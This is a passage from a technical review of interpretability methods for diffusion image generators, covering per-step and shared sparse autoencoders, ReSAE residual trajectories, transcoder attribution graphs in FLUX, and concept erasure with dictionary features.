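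Accuracy levelled off by the middle step, and after that only the detail changed. In one example, the predicted outline of a church left out the doors and windows at the last step, probably because more specific features were active there instead.

Tinaz and colleagues also used the bottleneck dictionaries to edit images at each stage. To place an object, they added the decoder directions of all features named after it inside one quadrant of the image and subtracted them everywhere else. To change the style, they added one feature's direction at every position. The placement test covers ten objects and four quadrants, so random placement would succeed 25% of the time. The style test covers three features at each stage (cartoon, painting, and sea and sand) and 1,000 prompts. They counted a style edit as a success if it moved the image at all towards the concept, as measured by CLIP.

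| Stage | Share of denoising | Object in the chosen quadrant | Style edit succeeds | Average rise in CLIP similarity | Change in the image (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | first 40% | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | next 40% | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | last 20% | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

Edits in the early stage moved objects, and edits in the middle stage changed the style but not the layout. The average rise in similarity separates the stages better than the success rate, which counts any increase, however small, as a success.

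However, the experiment did not treat the stages equally. The placement edits used a strength of 4,000 early on, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. The middle edits already distorted the picture, so stronger ones might not have moved anything, but the experiment can't rule out that they would have. Each stage also had its own dictionary, so the group chose the style features at the middle step and then looked for the features with the most similar names at the other two. If the first-step "cartoon" feature is a poor match, early style edits will fail even when the network could still change the style. A poor match is more likely at the first step, because the names given to a single feature were less alike there than at the last step.

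Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) measured when concepts can enter an image during denoising, without using a dictionary (*Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*). They started generating an image with one prompt, such as a photo of a person, and switched partway to another, such as a photo of an old person. They then used a vision-language model to check whether the new concept appeared in the result. They tested five image generators on about 800 combinations of concept and context. Style, weather, season and time of day had to be introduced early, while human attributes such as age could still be introduced midway.

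This may not contradict the successful style edits in the middle stage, because a new prompt has to act through the network's response to text, while Tinaz and colleagues changed the activations directly. A direct change may still work after the prompt has lost its influence. The dictionary results therefore show that the style can be changed midway, but not that the network normally settles it then.

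Sammani and colleagues also found that concepts had to enter earlier in rectified-flow models. Wan has the same training target as these models, so the stages measured on Stable Diffusion 1.4 may not apply to it.

A more basic drawback of separate training is that each dictionary numbers its features arbitrarily, so features of the middle step can't be matched to those of the first by number. Matching them by name works only for features that have a good name. Covering all 50 steps would also take 50 dictionaries per block.

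### One dictionary for every step

The simplest way to keep a feature's identity fixed is to train one dictionary on activations pooled from every denoising step. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) did this for a U-Net, treating each position at each step as a separate example. The encoder receives no information about the step. A feature keeps the same number and decoder direction throughout, so one can plot its activation from the first step to the last.

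The denoising step also shifts the activations, which makes features harder to follow. Suppose a texture always adds 2 to the second coordinate, while the step adds 3 to the first coordinate early on and subtracts 3 from it later. The same texture then appears as (3, 2) at an early step and (−3, 2) at a late one, and a dictionary limited to one active feature per activation needs two different features to represent it. If the encoder first removes the step's contribution, both activations become (0, 2), and one feature can respond to the texture at both steps.

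Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, gave the encoder a way to make this correction. Before encoding an activation x, they rescale and shift it by amounts that depend on the step t:

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x \cdot (1 + \text{scale}(t)) + \text{shift}(t)$$

A small network computes the scale and the shift, and the rest is a TopK autoencoder. The network's starting weights come from the part of the diffusion transformer that adjusts activations to the denoising step, so it doesn't have to learn the correction from scratch.

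The group trained one dictionary for each of the 28 blocks of the image transformer PixArt-α on 80,000 captioned photographs. They added noise to each photograph to match a chosen step and ran the network on the result, so the activations come from noised photographs, not from images the model was generating. They also tried training on a random sixteenth of the tokens to reduce overfitting. The 2025 version of *TIDE* describes a training loss with four terms. Two measure reconstruction, by squared error and by angle, and a third keeps the number of active features near a target. The fourth penalises differences between neighbouring steps, so if these features change smoothly during denoising, the loss is part of the reason.

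Giving the encoder the denoising step helped only modestly. With token sampling, it lowered the squared error on held-out photographs from 0.0126 to 0.0102. The cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions barely changed, rising from 0.962 to 0.964. Token sampling had more effect on the similarity, raising it from 0.935 to 0.962 in the plain autoencoder. The default dictionary has 73,728 features and a sparsity setting of 5%. If the 5% is a share of the whole dictionary, about 3,700 features are active at once, which makes close reconstruction much easier than with the 10 to 160 active in the SDXL Turbo dictionaries.

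TIDE's effect on image quality was mixed. Huang and colleagues replaced real activations with reconstructions and measured FID, a distance between generated and real images where lower is better. In their main comparison, PixArt-α scored 7.30 on its own, 7.45 with TIDE and 7.93 with a plain autoencoder. At block 27, however, the plain autoencoder scored 7.34 and TIDE 7.64. The choice of block made a larger difference, with TIDE scoring 10.49 at block 4 and 8.92 at block 10. The group concludes that deeper layers carry richer meaning. A simpler explanation is that an error at block 4 passes through 24 more blocks before the output.

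TIDE's features represent depth and lighting (near, far, shadow), classes such as eagles or Rococo buildings, and parts such as a beak, with the part features activating where the part appears in the image. To find these features, the researchers collected 1,000 images that share a chosen element, averaged the features over those images, and looked for the patches that best matched the average. Because this method starts from a chosen concept, it can show that the dictionary represents beaks, but not what share of its features a person could name.

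How much the step input helps seems to depend on the activations. Lei and Yao gave their shared SDXL dictionary a learned offset for each feature at each step. They then checked whether a concept's ten most representative features stayed the same across different stretches of denoising. Removing the offsets lowered the average overlap only from 0.735 to 0.720. By contrast, *DifFRACT* reports that without the step, FLUX transcoders for the text tokens had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

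Lei and Yao could also compare the same feature in different blocks. For most concepts, the share of activity in down.2.1 fell during denoising, while the shares in mid.0 and up.0.1 rose. For a horse or a train, the leading down.2.1 features were active early and faded as the up.0.1 features appeared. The training loss penalizes differences between the blocks' average feature activations, which would tend to hide differences between blocks rather than create them.

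All these shared dictionaries give a feature the same decoder direction at every step. If the network's direction for "horse" rotates gradually during denoising, different features have to represent it in turn. The dictionary then can't show whether the concept changed or only the network's encoding of it.

### One feature for a whole trajectory

Yeung and colleagues' method, ReSAE, gives each feature a separate direction at each denoising step but a single activation value for the whole trajectory. They developed it on the bottleneck updates of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They kept the updates from six of the 50 steps in each run, about ten steps apart. Their 50,000 images produced 3.2 million trajectories, one for each position in each image's 8 × 8 grid.

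ReSAE first removes the part of the activations that a linear formula can predict at one retained step from the step before, which is about two-thirds of the variance. An ordinary dictionary could instead be trained on all six activations joined into one vector of 7,680 numbers, 1,280 from each. But it would have to reproduce the predictable part too, so it would use many of its features for content that merely persists.

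The group begins by rescaling every coordinate at every step, so that the large ones don't dominate. For each pair of neighbouring retained steps and each position in the grid, they then fit a matrix W and an offset b that predict the later activation from the earlier one. The residual is whatever the prediction misses:

$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\,a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here, a_i is the rescaled activation at retained step i, numbered from 0 to 5. The first activation has no predecessor, so it stays whole. Together with the five residuals, it forms one training example:

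$$z = [a_0,\; r_1,\; r_2,\; r_3,\; r_4,\; r_5]$$

A second rescaling balances the six parts. A BatchTopK autoencoder with 3,840 features then learns to reconstruct these vectors using an average of 50 active features per trajectory.

Most of a decoder direction learned in this way describes changes, so a final calculation turns it back into activations. If u_i is the part of the direction that belongs to step i, with the second rescaling undone, the feature's trajectory φ is:

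$$\phi_0 = u_0, \qquad \phi_i = W_i\,\phi_{i-1} + u_i$$

Suppose each activation is a single number, there are only four steps, numbered 0 to 3, and W is always 0.8. A feature whose only entry is a 1 at step 1 then has the trajectory 0, 1, 0.8, 0.64, because the predictor multiplies its value by 0.8 at each later step.

The conversion loses no information, because anyone who has the predictors can rebuild the activations from the residuals. But it changes how much a missed feature adds to the error. If a dictionary misses the feature in this example, the squared error on the activations is 1 + 0.64 + 0.41 = 2.05. On the residuals it is 1, because the feature leaves no residual after step 1. If the dictionary misses a feature of the same size that enters at the last step, the error is 1 on both measures. Training on raw activations therefore gives the early feature about twice as much weight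 as the late one, while training on residuals gives them equal weight.

The general rule has the same form. Let a be the whole trajectory and â its reconstruction. L is the matrix that subtracts from each activation its prediction from the previous one, leaving out the offsets, and Σ contains the scales from the second rescaling. The training error is then:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 = (a - \hat{a})^{\top} L^{\top} \Sigma^{-2} L\,(a - \hat{a})$$

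where x is the rescaled training example. Training on raw trajectories uses the same formula without L, so it counts an error again at every step to which it persists.

Yeung and colleagues compared ReSAE with a dictionary of the same size trained on raw trajectories. ReSAE explained less of the variance of the activations (0.47 against 0.58) but more of the variance of the residuals (0.31 against 0.18). At the last transition between steps, ReSAE explained 0.25 of the residual variance and the raw dictionary explained 0.03. Each dictionary does better on the quantity it was trained to reconstruct, so these results confirm the reasoning but don't show which dictionary is better. A fairer test supplies the true previous activation and measures how well each dictionary completes the next one. The linear predictor alone explains 0.67 of the variance, the raw dictionary raises this to 0.72, and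 ReSAE raises it to 0.76.

ReSAE's features are also easier to place in time. In 64% of them, at least three-fifths of the change falls on a single transition, compared with 4% in the raw dictionary. This measure counts only change that the linear predictor misses, which favours ReSAE. The gap is much smaller with plain differences between neighbouring steps, at 59% and 37%. More of ReSAE's features also peak at the last two transitions, 21% compared with 3%.

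The late features are harder to interpret. The published examples are an early feature for images with a woman as the main subject, a middle one for the lawn or driveway in front of a house, and a late one for necklaces on display busts. Of the eight late features the selection rule picked, only the necklace feature's six strongest images had an object in common.

### Finding when the prompt changed

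Yeung and colleagues tested whether the features record when a change happened. Using 290 pairs of prompts from RIEBench, they started each image with one prompt and switched to the other at one of four steps. They measured how each feature's activation differed from a run without the switch, averaged over the edited object. They then trained a linear classifier to identify the switch step from these differences, a task where guessing would be right 25% of the time.

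| Dictionary | Explained variance, activations | Explained variance, residuals | Switch identified, all features | Switch identified, five features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReSAE | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Raw trajectories | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| One per step, trained on residuals | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| One shared by all steps | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

Early switches change the picture more than late ones, so the size of the difference partly reveals the timing. With size removed, ReSAE's accuracy rose to 0.54, while the raw dictionary's fell to 0.27, close to chance. The activations without a dictionary reached 0.60, so ReSAE keeps most of the timing information.

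The group also identified when the switch happened without using a classifier. They took the five features that changed most and added up how much each one normally changes at each transition. This identified the right step in 60% of cases with ReSAE and 25% with the raw dictionary, which assigned nearly every switch to the first transition. As a check, they generated images with the second prompt from the start, and ReSAE assigned 260 of these 290 images to the first transition.

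The per-step dictionaries scored highest when the classifier could use every feature. Each of their features belongs to one step, so the classifier can tell when a change happened from which features changed. With only the five most informative features, they scored about the same as ReSAE. The per-step design is therefore at least as good as ReSAE for identifying when a change happened. The argument for ReSAE is that its features can also be followed from one step to the next. No design was clearly better for steering. The per-step dictionaries differ from the dictionaries of Tinaz and colleagues, which learned from the updates themselves rather than from residuals.

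ReSAE's lead over the raw dictionary also depends on dictionary size. When the classifier could use every feature, ReSAE scored 0.51 and the raw dictionary 0.32 with 1,920 features each. With 15,360 features each, they scored 0.35 and 0.33, a difference within the margin of error, although ReSAE still led on the five-feature test. The main dictionary has 3,840 features, only half the number of values in a trajectory, so ReSAE's advantage with all features may be small at larger, more typical sizes.

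Yeung and colleagues repeated the test on DiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer that generates images from a class label instead of a prompt. They switched the class at one of three steps and compared ReSAE with their own version of the TIDE design, matched for sparsity and number of parameters. With five features, ReSAE identified the step in 62% of cases and the TIDE-style dictionary in 54%, where chance is 33%. With all features, the figures were 80% and 51%. But the size of the change alone did better than the features, identifying the step in 85% of cases for ReSAE and 90% for the TIDE-style dictionary. When the researchers removed the size of the change, the two dictionaries did equally well with five features, though ReSAE kept its lead with all of them. The result therefore carries over to a transformer, but less decisively than the headline comparison suggests.

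On this model, one predictor shared by all positions worked better on new images than a separate one for each position. A shared predictor is also convenient for video, because a clip has tens of thousands of positions and storing a set of matrices for each would be impractical.

The group lists several limits. They trained one dictionary per design and studied one layer of each model with one sampling schedule. The predictors are linear, so content that only a nonlinear formula could predict stays in the residuals. The method shows when and where a feature changes but not what it means or whether it causes anything, and five features were not enough to tell what kind of edit had been made. A further limit of the design is that the encoder needs activations from all six steps, so it can't read a feature while the image is still forming, which Tinaz and colleagues did at the first step.

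| Design | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| One dictionary per step (Tinaz and colleagues) | What the network represents at a chosen step, even the first, and which edits work there | Whether features from different steps are the same, unless researchers match them afterwards |
| One shared dictionary (*SAeUron*) | How strongly the same feature is active at each step | Whether a concept changed or only its direction did; it dates changes poorly |
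| One dictionary with the step as an input (Huang and colleagues; Lei and Yao) | The same feature at each step, with some correction for shifts caused by the step | How a feature's direction changes, because the decoder direction is fixed |
| One dictionary of residual trajectories (Yeung and colleagues) | At which transition a feature enters, and how its direction develops afterwards | Any feature before generation ends; what a feature means or causes |

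## What do transcoders show that sparse autoencoders do not?

The dictionaries described so far show that a feature is active, and sometimes at which step it appears, but not how the network computed it. Transcoders let researchers trace a feature back to the earlier features that produced it. In image generators, this has revealed links from words in the prompt to parts of the picture. The tracing is incomplete, and it takes the attention pattern as given rather than explaining it.

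### Predicting a layer instead of copying it

Most transcoders imitate the feed-forward network of a transformer block, also called an MLP. Let x be the vector that enters this network and y = MLP(x) the vector that leaves it. An autoencoder (SAE) trained on the output minimises the first loss below, and a transcoder (TC) minimises the second:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \lVert y - \text{SAE}(y) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

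As before, z is the list of activation values and λ sets the sparsity penalty. The autoencoder reconstructs y from y itself, so it can succeed without capturing how the layer turned x into y. The transcoder receives only x and has to predict y using a few features at a time. After training, it can replace the layer.

To see why this helps with tracing, suppose one neuron in the layer outputs max(0, v − 5) and an earlier feature adds 2 to v. The output stays at 0 if v would otherwise be 3, but rises by 2 if v would otherwise be 10. An autoencoder feature usually draws on many such neurons, so researchers must measure an earlier feature's effect on it separately for each input. A transcoder replaces the neurons with features whose scores, before the final ReLU, are plain sums.

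Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used this property to trace features in language models. The direct contribution of an earlier feature i to the score of a later feature j, for the same token, is:

$$z_i \, \bigl( f^{\text{dec}}_i \cdot f^{\text{enc}}_j \bigr)$$

The first vector is the earlier feature's decoder direction, and the second is the row of the later encoder that scores feature j. If they are (0.6, 0.8) and (2, 1), their dot product is 2, and an activation of 3 in the earlier feature adds 6 to the later feature's score. If the encoder row is (2, −2) instead, the dot product is −0.4 and the same activation subtracts 1.2, so the earlier feature suppresses the later one. The dot product depends only on trained weights, so it is the same for every input.

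Dunefsky and colleagues tried to identify features without reading the texts that activated them. For one feature in GPT-2 Small, its connections led back to features for semicolons, years, opening brackets and surnames. They guessed that it responded to semicolons inside academic citations, and the texts that activated it confirmed this. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features interpretable, a difference too small to favour either method.

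Later tests found a larger difference. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) gave a language model a description of each feature and asked it to separate texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. With 32 active features on Pythia-160M, its answers were right 78.7% of the time for transcoder features and 70.2% for autoencoder features. But the transcoder was a slightly worse substitute for the layer, raising Pythia's prediction loss by 1.23%, compared with 1.10% for the autoencoder. With 64 active features, the increases were 1.46% and 0.79%.

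Paulo and colleagues' remedy is the skip transcoder, which adds a linear map from input to output so that the sparse features don't have to reproduce the linear part of the layer's computation. It beat the autoencoder on interpretability and loss in all four language models they tested. The drawback is that part of the output comes from this dense map, which they left for others to interpret.

### Transcoders in FLUX

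*DifFRACT* applied the method to the denoising network of an image generator, FLUX.1 schnell. At 512 × 512 pixels, each of the network's double-stream blocks processes 1,024 image tokens and 512 text tokens. The image and text streams interact only in joint attention, so a connection from a text feature to an image feature has a clear meaning. The researchers trained one transcoder per stream for each of the first 16 blocks, 32 in all, each with 49,152 features.

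The encoder also receives the denoising step, as in TIDE, though this made almost no difference to the image transcoders. The image transcoders used between 82 and 605 features per token, depending on the block, and left 4% to 30% of the variance unexplained. The text transcoders left about 1% or less. The researchers suggest that the text networks are easier to imitate because they change their input less.

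For blocks 6, 12 and 18, the group also trained autoencoders with the same architecture, data and step input. Both kinds of dictionary had to produce the same layer output, so their errors are comparable. At equal sparsity, the transcoders did as well as the autoencoders or modestly better in both streams of all three blocks. This is a strong result because an autoencoder receives as input the same output it has to produce. The ability to trace features therefore did not reduce accuracy here.

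Errors build up when all 32 transcoders replace their layers at once. The images keep their composition, objects and style, but textures and small objects change. The final latent images had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the originals.

The features differ with depth. In block 6, image features respond to vertical edges and red areas, for example. In block 12, they respond to cat eyes, hands gripping objects, mirror reflections and the edges of shadows. In block 18, they respond to layout, such as the surface on which objects stand. Text features respond to specific phrases in early blocks, but by block 18 most of those examined respond to the end-of-prompt marker. The researchers picked these examples from the 256 features in each transcoder that scored highest for strong and frequent activation, so a typical feature may be less clear. Shabalin and colleagues found features for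 hats and faces at the same depth, but they trained on the full activation.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows which earlier features raised or lowered the score of one target feature, for one prompt, one starting noise, one token and one denoising step. The researchers first run FLUX normally and record its internal values, then build a replacement model in which every path between features is linear. This model keeps the recorded attention weights between tokens and the recorded normalisation divisors, but the content that attention moves between tokens can still vary. It replaces each feed-forward network with its transcoder plus an error term, which is the part of the recorded output that the transcoder missed.

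The error terms make the replacement exact, apart from rounding, but only on the input used to compute them. Shi and colleagues describe the same use of error terms in the circuit tracing method that Ameisen and colleagues developed for language models in 2025.

The contribution of a source feature i to the target is then:

$$A_i = z_i \, \bigl( g \odot \text{gate} \bigr)^{\top} f^{\text{dec}}_i$$

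It is the source's activation multiplied by the effect that one unit of its decoder direction has on the target's score. Each entry of the gradient g gives the change in the target's score if the matching coordinate of the running total after the source's block rises by one. The gate contains the multipliers that FLUX applies to the feed-forward network's output at that denoising step, and ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate.

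Here g plays the same role as the encoder row in Dunefsky and colleagues' formula, but it also covers paths through attention, including those from text tokens to image tokens. Attention varies with the prompt, so g does too. The FLUX graphs therefore lack one advantage of the original method, which finds connections that hold for every input.

Error terms and the vectors that enter the first block contribute in a similar way. Before pruning, all contributions add up exactly to the target's score minus a constant.

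A single backward pass through the replacement model gives every contribution to the target. The researchers repeat this for the most influential sources, 50 at a time, up to a limit of 1,000 passes, which takes about 40 minutes on one H100 GPU. Sources they never expand go into further error terms. The median graph for an image feature has about 10,400 nodes, largely because it lists features, errors and inputs separately for every token. Adding these up across tokens leaves 900 nodes.

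Pruning ranks the remaining features by their influence on the target along all paths. Within each stream, it keeps the smallest set of features that carries 80% of the influence, then the connections that carry 98% of the influence that remains. The median pruned graph has 310 nodes and about 16,000 connections. This is too large to read in full, so the researchers inspected 50 to 100 nodes per graph and grouped features that respond to the same words.

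They also checked the graphs against the unmodified network by removing one feature at a time and measuring how the others changed. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects averaged 0.68 for graphs of image features and 0.55 for graphs of text features, where 1 is perfect agreement. Ameisen and colleagues reported 0.72 for a language model in a similar test. A graph is a fair guide to which connections matter most, but any single connection needs to be tested separately.

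### From text to image during denoising

The group traced 20 image features at each of the four denoising steps. Sources in the text stream supplied 89.9% of the attribution at the first step and 5.4% at the last, and the share of connections that cross between streams fell from 14.9% to 2.0%. The researchers repeated the analysis on FLUX.1 dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which take 50 and 40 steps, at matching levels of noise:

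| Share of attribution from the text stream | Pure noise | About 75% noise | About 50% noise | About 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 schnell | 89.9% | 28.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 77.9% | 19.6% | 10.8% | 6.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 91.5% | 69.0% | 56.2% | 36.1% |

In both FLUX models, most of the shift happens by the second measurement. Stable Diffusion 3.5 shifts in the same direction but more slowly, partly because the prompt's own vectors continue to contribute directly. At the lowest noise level they supply 17.2% of the attribution, compared with about 1% in the FLUX models.

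Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps of FLUX.1 schnell removed the cat from 72.2% of 36 images, while suppressing them during the last two steps removed it from none, which is consistent with the graphs. Although the text share is low at the end, the prompt still matters to the picture because the image tokens now hold the content it supplied earlier.

### Cats, dogs and baseball bats

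In these interventions, the researchers multiply a feature's activation by a number α. Setting α to 0 would switch the feature off, but most of the suppression tests use values between −15 and −80, which push the network hard in the opposite direction. A large effect therefore shows what a direction can do to the image, but is weaker evidence of how much the feature contributes in normal use. Strong pushes can also ruin the image, as they can with autoencoder features. When the researchers raised a "right" feature and lowered a "left" one, a strength of 10 put a red object in the right half of 85% of images, but a strength of 30 made 59 of 80 images unrecognizable.

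In the graph of a cat feature, one text feature had many negative connections and was most active on the word "dog". The researchers suspected that this feature suppresses cats in images of dogs, and tested this on 36 images made from dog prompts. Suppressing the dog features at −60 removed the dog from 29 images but produced a cat in only one. Inverting the suspected suppressor alone never produced a cat. Doing both, at −20 and −30, turned the dog into a cat in 13 images. The combined test also suppressed the dog features less strongly, so it doesn't isolate the suppressor's effect, but it supports the graph's prediction that the feature matters.

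Graphs can also reveal features that a search by activation would miss. For the prompt "a baseball bat on a table", some of the strongest sources of the bat feature were active on related words, such as "batter" and "glove", rather than on the words for the bat itself. Annotators judged that suppressing these context features left a bat-like shape without its identity in 87.5% of images, compared with 27.1% when the researchers suppressed the bat's own features. A vision-language model that labelled the same images put the first figure at only 37.5%, still above the second, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

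Some of the image generator's failures show up as broken links between the streams. For prompts such as "a room without a cat", a text feature for emptiness is active on "without", but the cat usually appears. Amplifying the emptiness features raised the share of images without a cat only from 8.75% to 12.5%, while suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from all 80 images. The text stream evidently represents the negation, but this has little effect on the image.

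### Does the graph choose better features?

The colour experiments compare graphs with simpler ways of choosing features. FLUX often draws a stop sign in red when the prompt asks for a white one. The graph of an image feature for red showed that this happens because text features that associate "stop sign" with red outweigh those for the requested colour. Suppressing the red feature and three of these text features usually corrected the picture.

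This could result from changing four features instead of one. The researchers therefore changed four features every time, always including the red feature, and varied how they chose the other three. They used eight prompts with 30 images each and a strength of −80, and one annotator labelled the results without knowing which method was used.

| How the three extra features were chosen | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
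|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only, no extra features | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The three rules based on activation need no graph, so someone with an autoencoder could use them too. The best of them, co-activation, did almost as well as the graph, and the 5.4-point difference in the requested colour is not statistically significant. The graph's clearer advantage was that it destroyed fewer objects, but under the vision-language model's labels that gap shrank from 7.9 points to 2.5 and was no longer significant.

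With only eight prompts, a single prompt can also strongly affect the results. The graph's features destroyed the object in all 30 images of a blue strawberry, but in only three other images. The researchers had also already seen the graph's features succeed on three of the eight prompts.

The same comparison on the other two models gave the graph a larger lead. These figures come from the vision-language model and cover only images that were red before the intervention:

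| Model | Requested colour: graph | Requested colour: co-activation | Object destroyed: graph | Object destroyed: co-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 schnell | 79.3% | 72.1% | 13.5% | 18.0% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 81.9% | 62.7% | 7.2% | 31.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 65.7% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 57.6% |

The results agree across three models, so the graph probably helps in choosing features, most clearly on FLUX.1 dev. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, steering with the features it selects still destroys a third of the objects. The group didn't test autoencoder steering methods directly, so the result only compares ways of choosing features within one transcoder dictionary.

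### What the graphs leave out

For image features, the features in a pruned graph account for 46% of the target's score, after subtracting the constant. Error terms, which have no readable explanation, account for 30%, the vectors entering the first block account for 12%, and pruning small contributions removes the rest. Graphs of text features are much more complete, at 84%, but the image graphs are more interesting to anyone studying how a picture forms.

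Because attention is frozen, a graph can show that information moved from the word "red" to a patch of the image, but not why that patch attended to that word.

The graphs also stop after block 15. The last three double-stream blocks and all 38 single-stream blocks run as usual, so the effect of an intervention passes through 41 blocks outside the graphs before it reaches the image. Covering the single-stream blocks would have taken 38 more transcoders, which exceeded the group's computing budget. The case studies came from an exploratory search through roughly 2,000 features and 150 graphs, so they show that such circuits exist, but not how often a randomly chosen feature would yield one.

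### Removing concepts where the text enters

A transcoder can also permanently replace a layer. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) used one to stop Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1 dev from generating chosen styles and objects. It replaced the small layer that passes the text encoder's output into the image generator. They could train it without generating images, using only prompts, the text encoder and that layer, so the work provides no evidence about features inside the denoising network.

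To remove a concept, the group finds the 32 features that are active on each of the concept's words and pairs them with the 32 that are active on an empty token. It then replaces each concept feature's decoder direction with a rescaled copy of its partner's. For example, if a concept feature has an activation of 4 and its partner has an activation of 2 and a direction d, the new direction is d × 2/4. An activation of 4 then produces 2d, which is the partner's usual contribution. Together, these changes make the image generator process the word as if it were an empty token. They also affect other words that share those features, so the tests also measure how well the model still draws other concepts of the same kind.

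The main comparison is with UCE, an earlier method that edits a model's weights with a direct formula. A concept counts as removed if a vision-language model no longer recognises it. The last column, calculated from recognition rates for unedited models, shows how often a concept would count as removed without any edit.

| Model and task | Removed: transcoder | Removed: UCE | Others kept: transcoder | Others kept: UCE | "Removed" with no edit |
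|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, styles | 69.6% | 61.8% | 67.3% | 61.9% | 37.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, objects | 68.0% | 84.5% | 93.0% | 82.2% | 5.7% |
| FLUX.1 dev, styles | 88.6% | 67.4% | 36.1% | 34.8% | 68.2% |
| FLUX.1 dev, objects | 93.2% | 87.5% | 96.6% | 82.3% | 4.7% |

The transcoder does better on three of the four tasks, but UCE removes more objects from Stable Diffusion 3.5, though it also damages other objects. The style results on FLUX need careful interpretation because the unedited model rarely produces a recognisable style. UCE's score of 67.4% is no better than the unedited model's, while the transcoder improves on the unedited model by about 20 points.

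Kumar and colleagues argue that their edit is harder to remove than an autoencoder, which a user with access to the model can detach. That is true of a copy that contains only the edited layer, but if the model's weights are public, anyone can restore the layer from the original release. The edit does offer some protection against hostile prompts. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, it reduced the success rate of one automated attack from 58.1% to 25.2%.

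### Transcoders and video

There appears to be no published transcoder for a video generator. Apart from the work on image generators, the closest examples come from models that analyse images. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses transcoders on the image encoders CLIP and DINO, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds attribution graphs for Gemma 3 4B, which takes in images and produces text. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) studies a variant in which features from one layer help predict the outputs of that layer and all later layers.

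The FLUX method should broadly apply to video transformers, since they also have feed-forward networks that add to a running total and attention weights that researchers can freeze. Wan uses its text vectors without updating them, so the prompt would enter a graph as a fixed input rather than a changing stream of features.

The size of the attention patterns is a greater obstacle. The 81-frame Wan clip described earlier has 32,760 tokens, compared with 1,536 in the FLUX experiments. Attention has a weight for every pair of tokens, so each frozen pattern would be about 450 times as large. Freezing attention would also hide more in video than in images, because attention carries information about a moving object between frames. A graph could show that a feature in one frame contributed to a feature in the next, but not how the network matched the object across the two frames.

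## Can the features be used to change what a model generates?

Dictionary features can change what a diffusion model generates. In image generators, they can stop the model from drawing a chosen object or style, but edits strong enough to remove an object often spoil the picture. The features are more reliable for detecting a concept than for removing it. Most of the evidence comes from image generators with a U-Net, and a study of music generators offers a comparison.

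### Reversing a concept's features

The main test has been concept erasure. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja erase concepts without changing the model's weights. They pass one block's activations through a dictionary and alter selected features. They used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned for UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 kinds of objects and 50 artistic styles, and trained separate dictionaries for objects and styles on different upsampling blocks.

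To choose the features for a concept c, they score each feature i at each denoising step t:

$$\text{score}_{i,t} = \frac{\mu_{i,t}(c)}{\sum_j \mu_{j,t}(c)} - \frac{\mu_{i,t}(\neg c)}{\sum_j \mu_{j,t}(\neg c)}$$

Here μ is the feature's average activation over images with the concept (c) or without it (¬c). As in RIEBench, each feature's score is based on its share of the total activation, but this score compares two sets of images instead of two regions. Most features score close to zero for any given concept. The highest-scoring features for dogs included ones for ears and paws.

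During generation, the method multiplies each selected feature's activation by a negative number:

$$z_i' = \gamma\,\mu_{i,t}(c)\,z_i \quad \text{if } z_i > \mu_{i,t}$$

The strength γ is negative, and μ without a concept is the average over all the validation images, so weak activations stay unchanged. Suppose a feature has an activation of 3 and averages 2 on images of the concept. With γ = −1 its activation becomes −6, and with γ = −10 it becomes −60. Like DifFRACT's suppression tests, this goes further than switching the feature off. Switching it off could let the concept survive in unselected features or in the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, which SAeUron adds back.

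UnlearnCanvas uses image classifiers to score the results. "Removed" is the share of images in which the classifier no longer recognises the unwanted concept. The other columns show how often it still recognises everything else. ESD and SalUn are fine-tuning methods, and UCE is the weight-editing method that Kumar and colleagues also used for comparison.

| Method | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
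|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 95.8% | 99.1% | 99.4% | 78.8% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% | 92.2% | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| UCE | 98.4% | 60.2% | 47.7% | 94.3% | 39.4% | 34.7% |

SAeUron had the best average over all six columns, 94.0% against 92.4% for SalUn, because it removed styles while damaging little else. Objects were harder to remove, and SalUn did better on them. A strength of −1 worked for every style, but each object needed its own strength and number of features.

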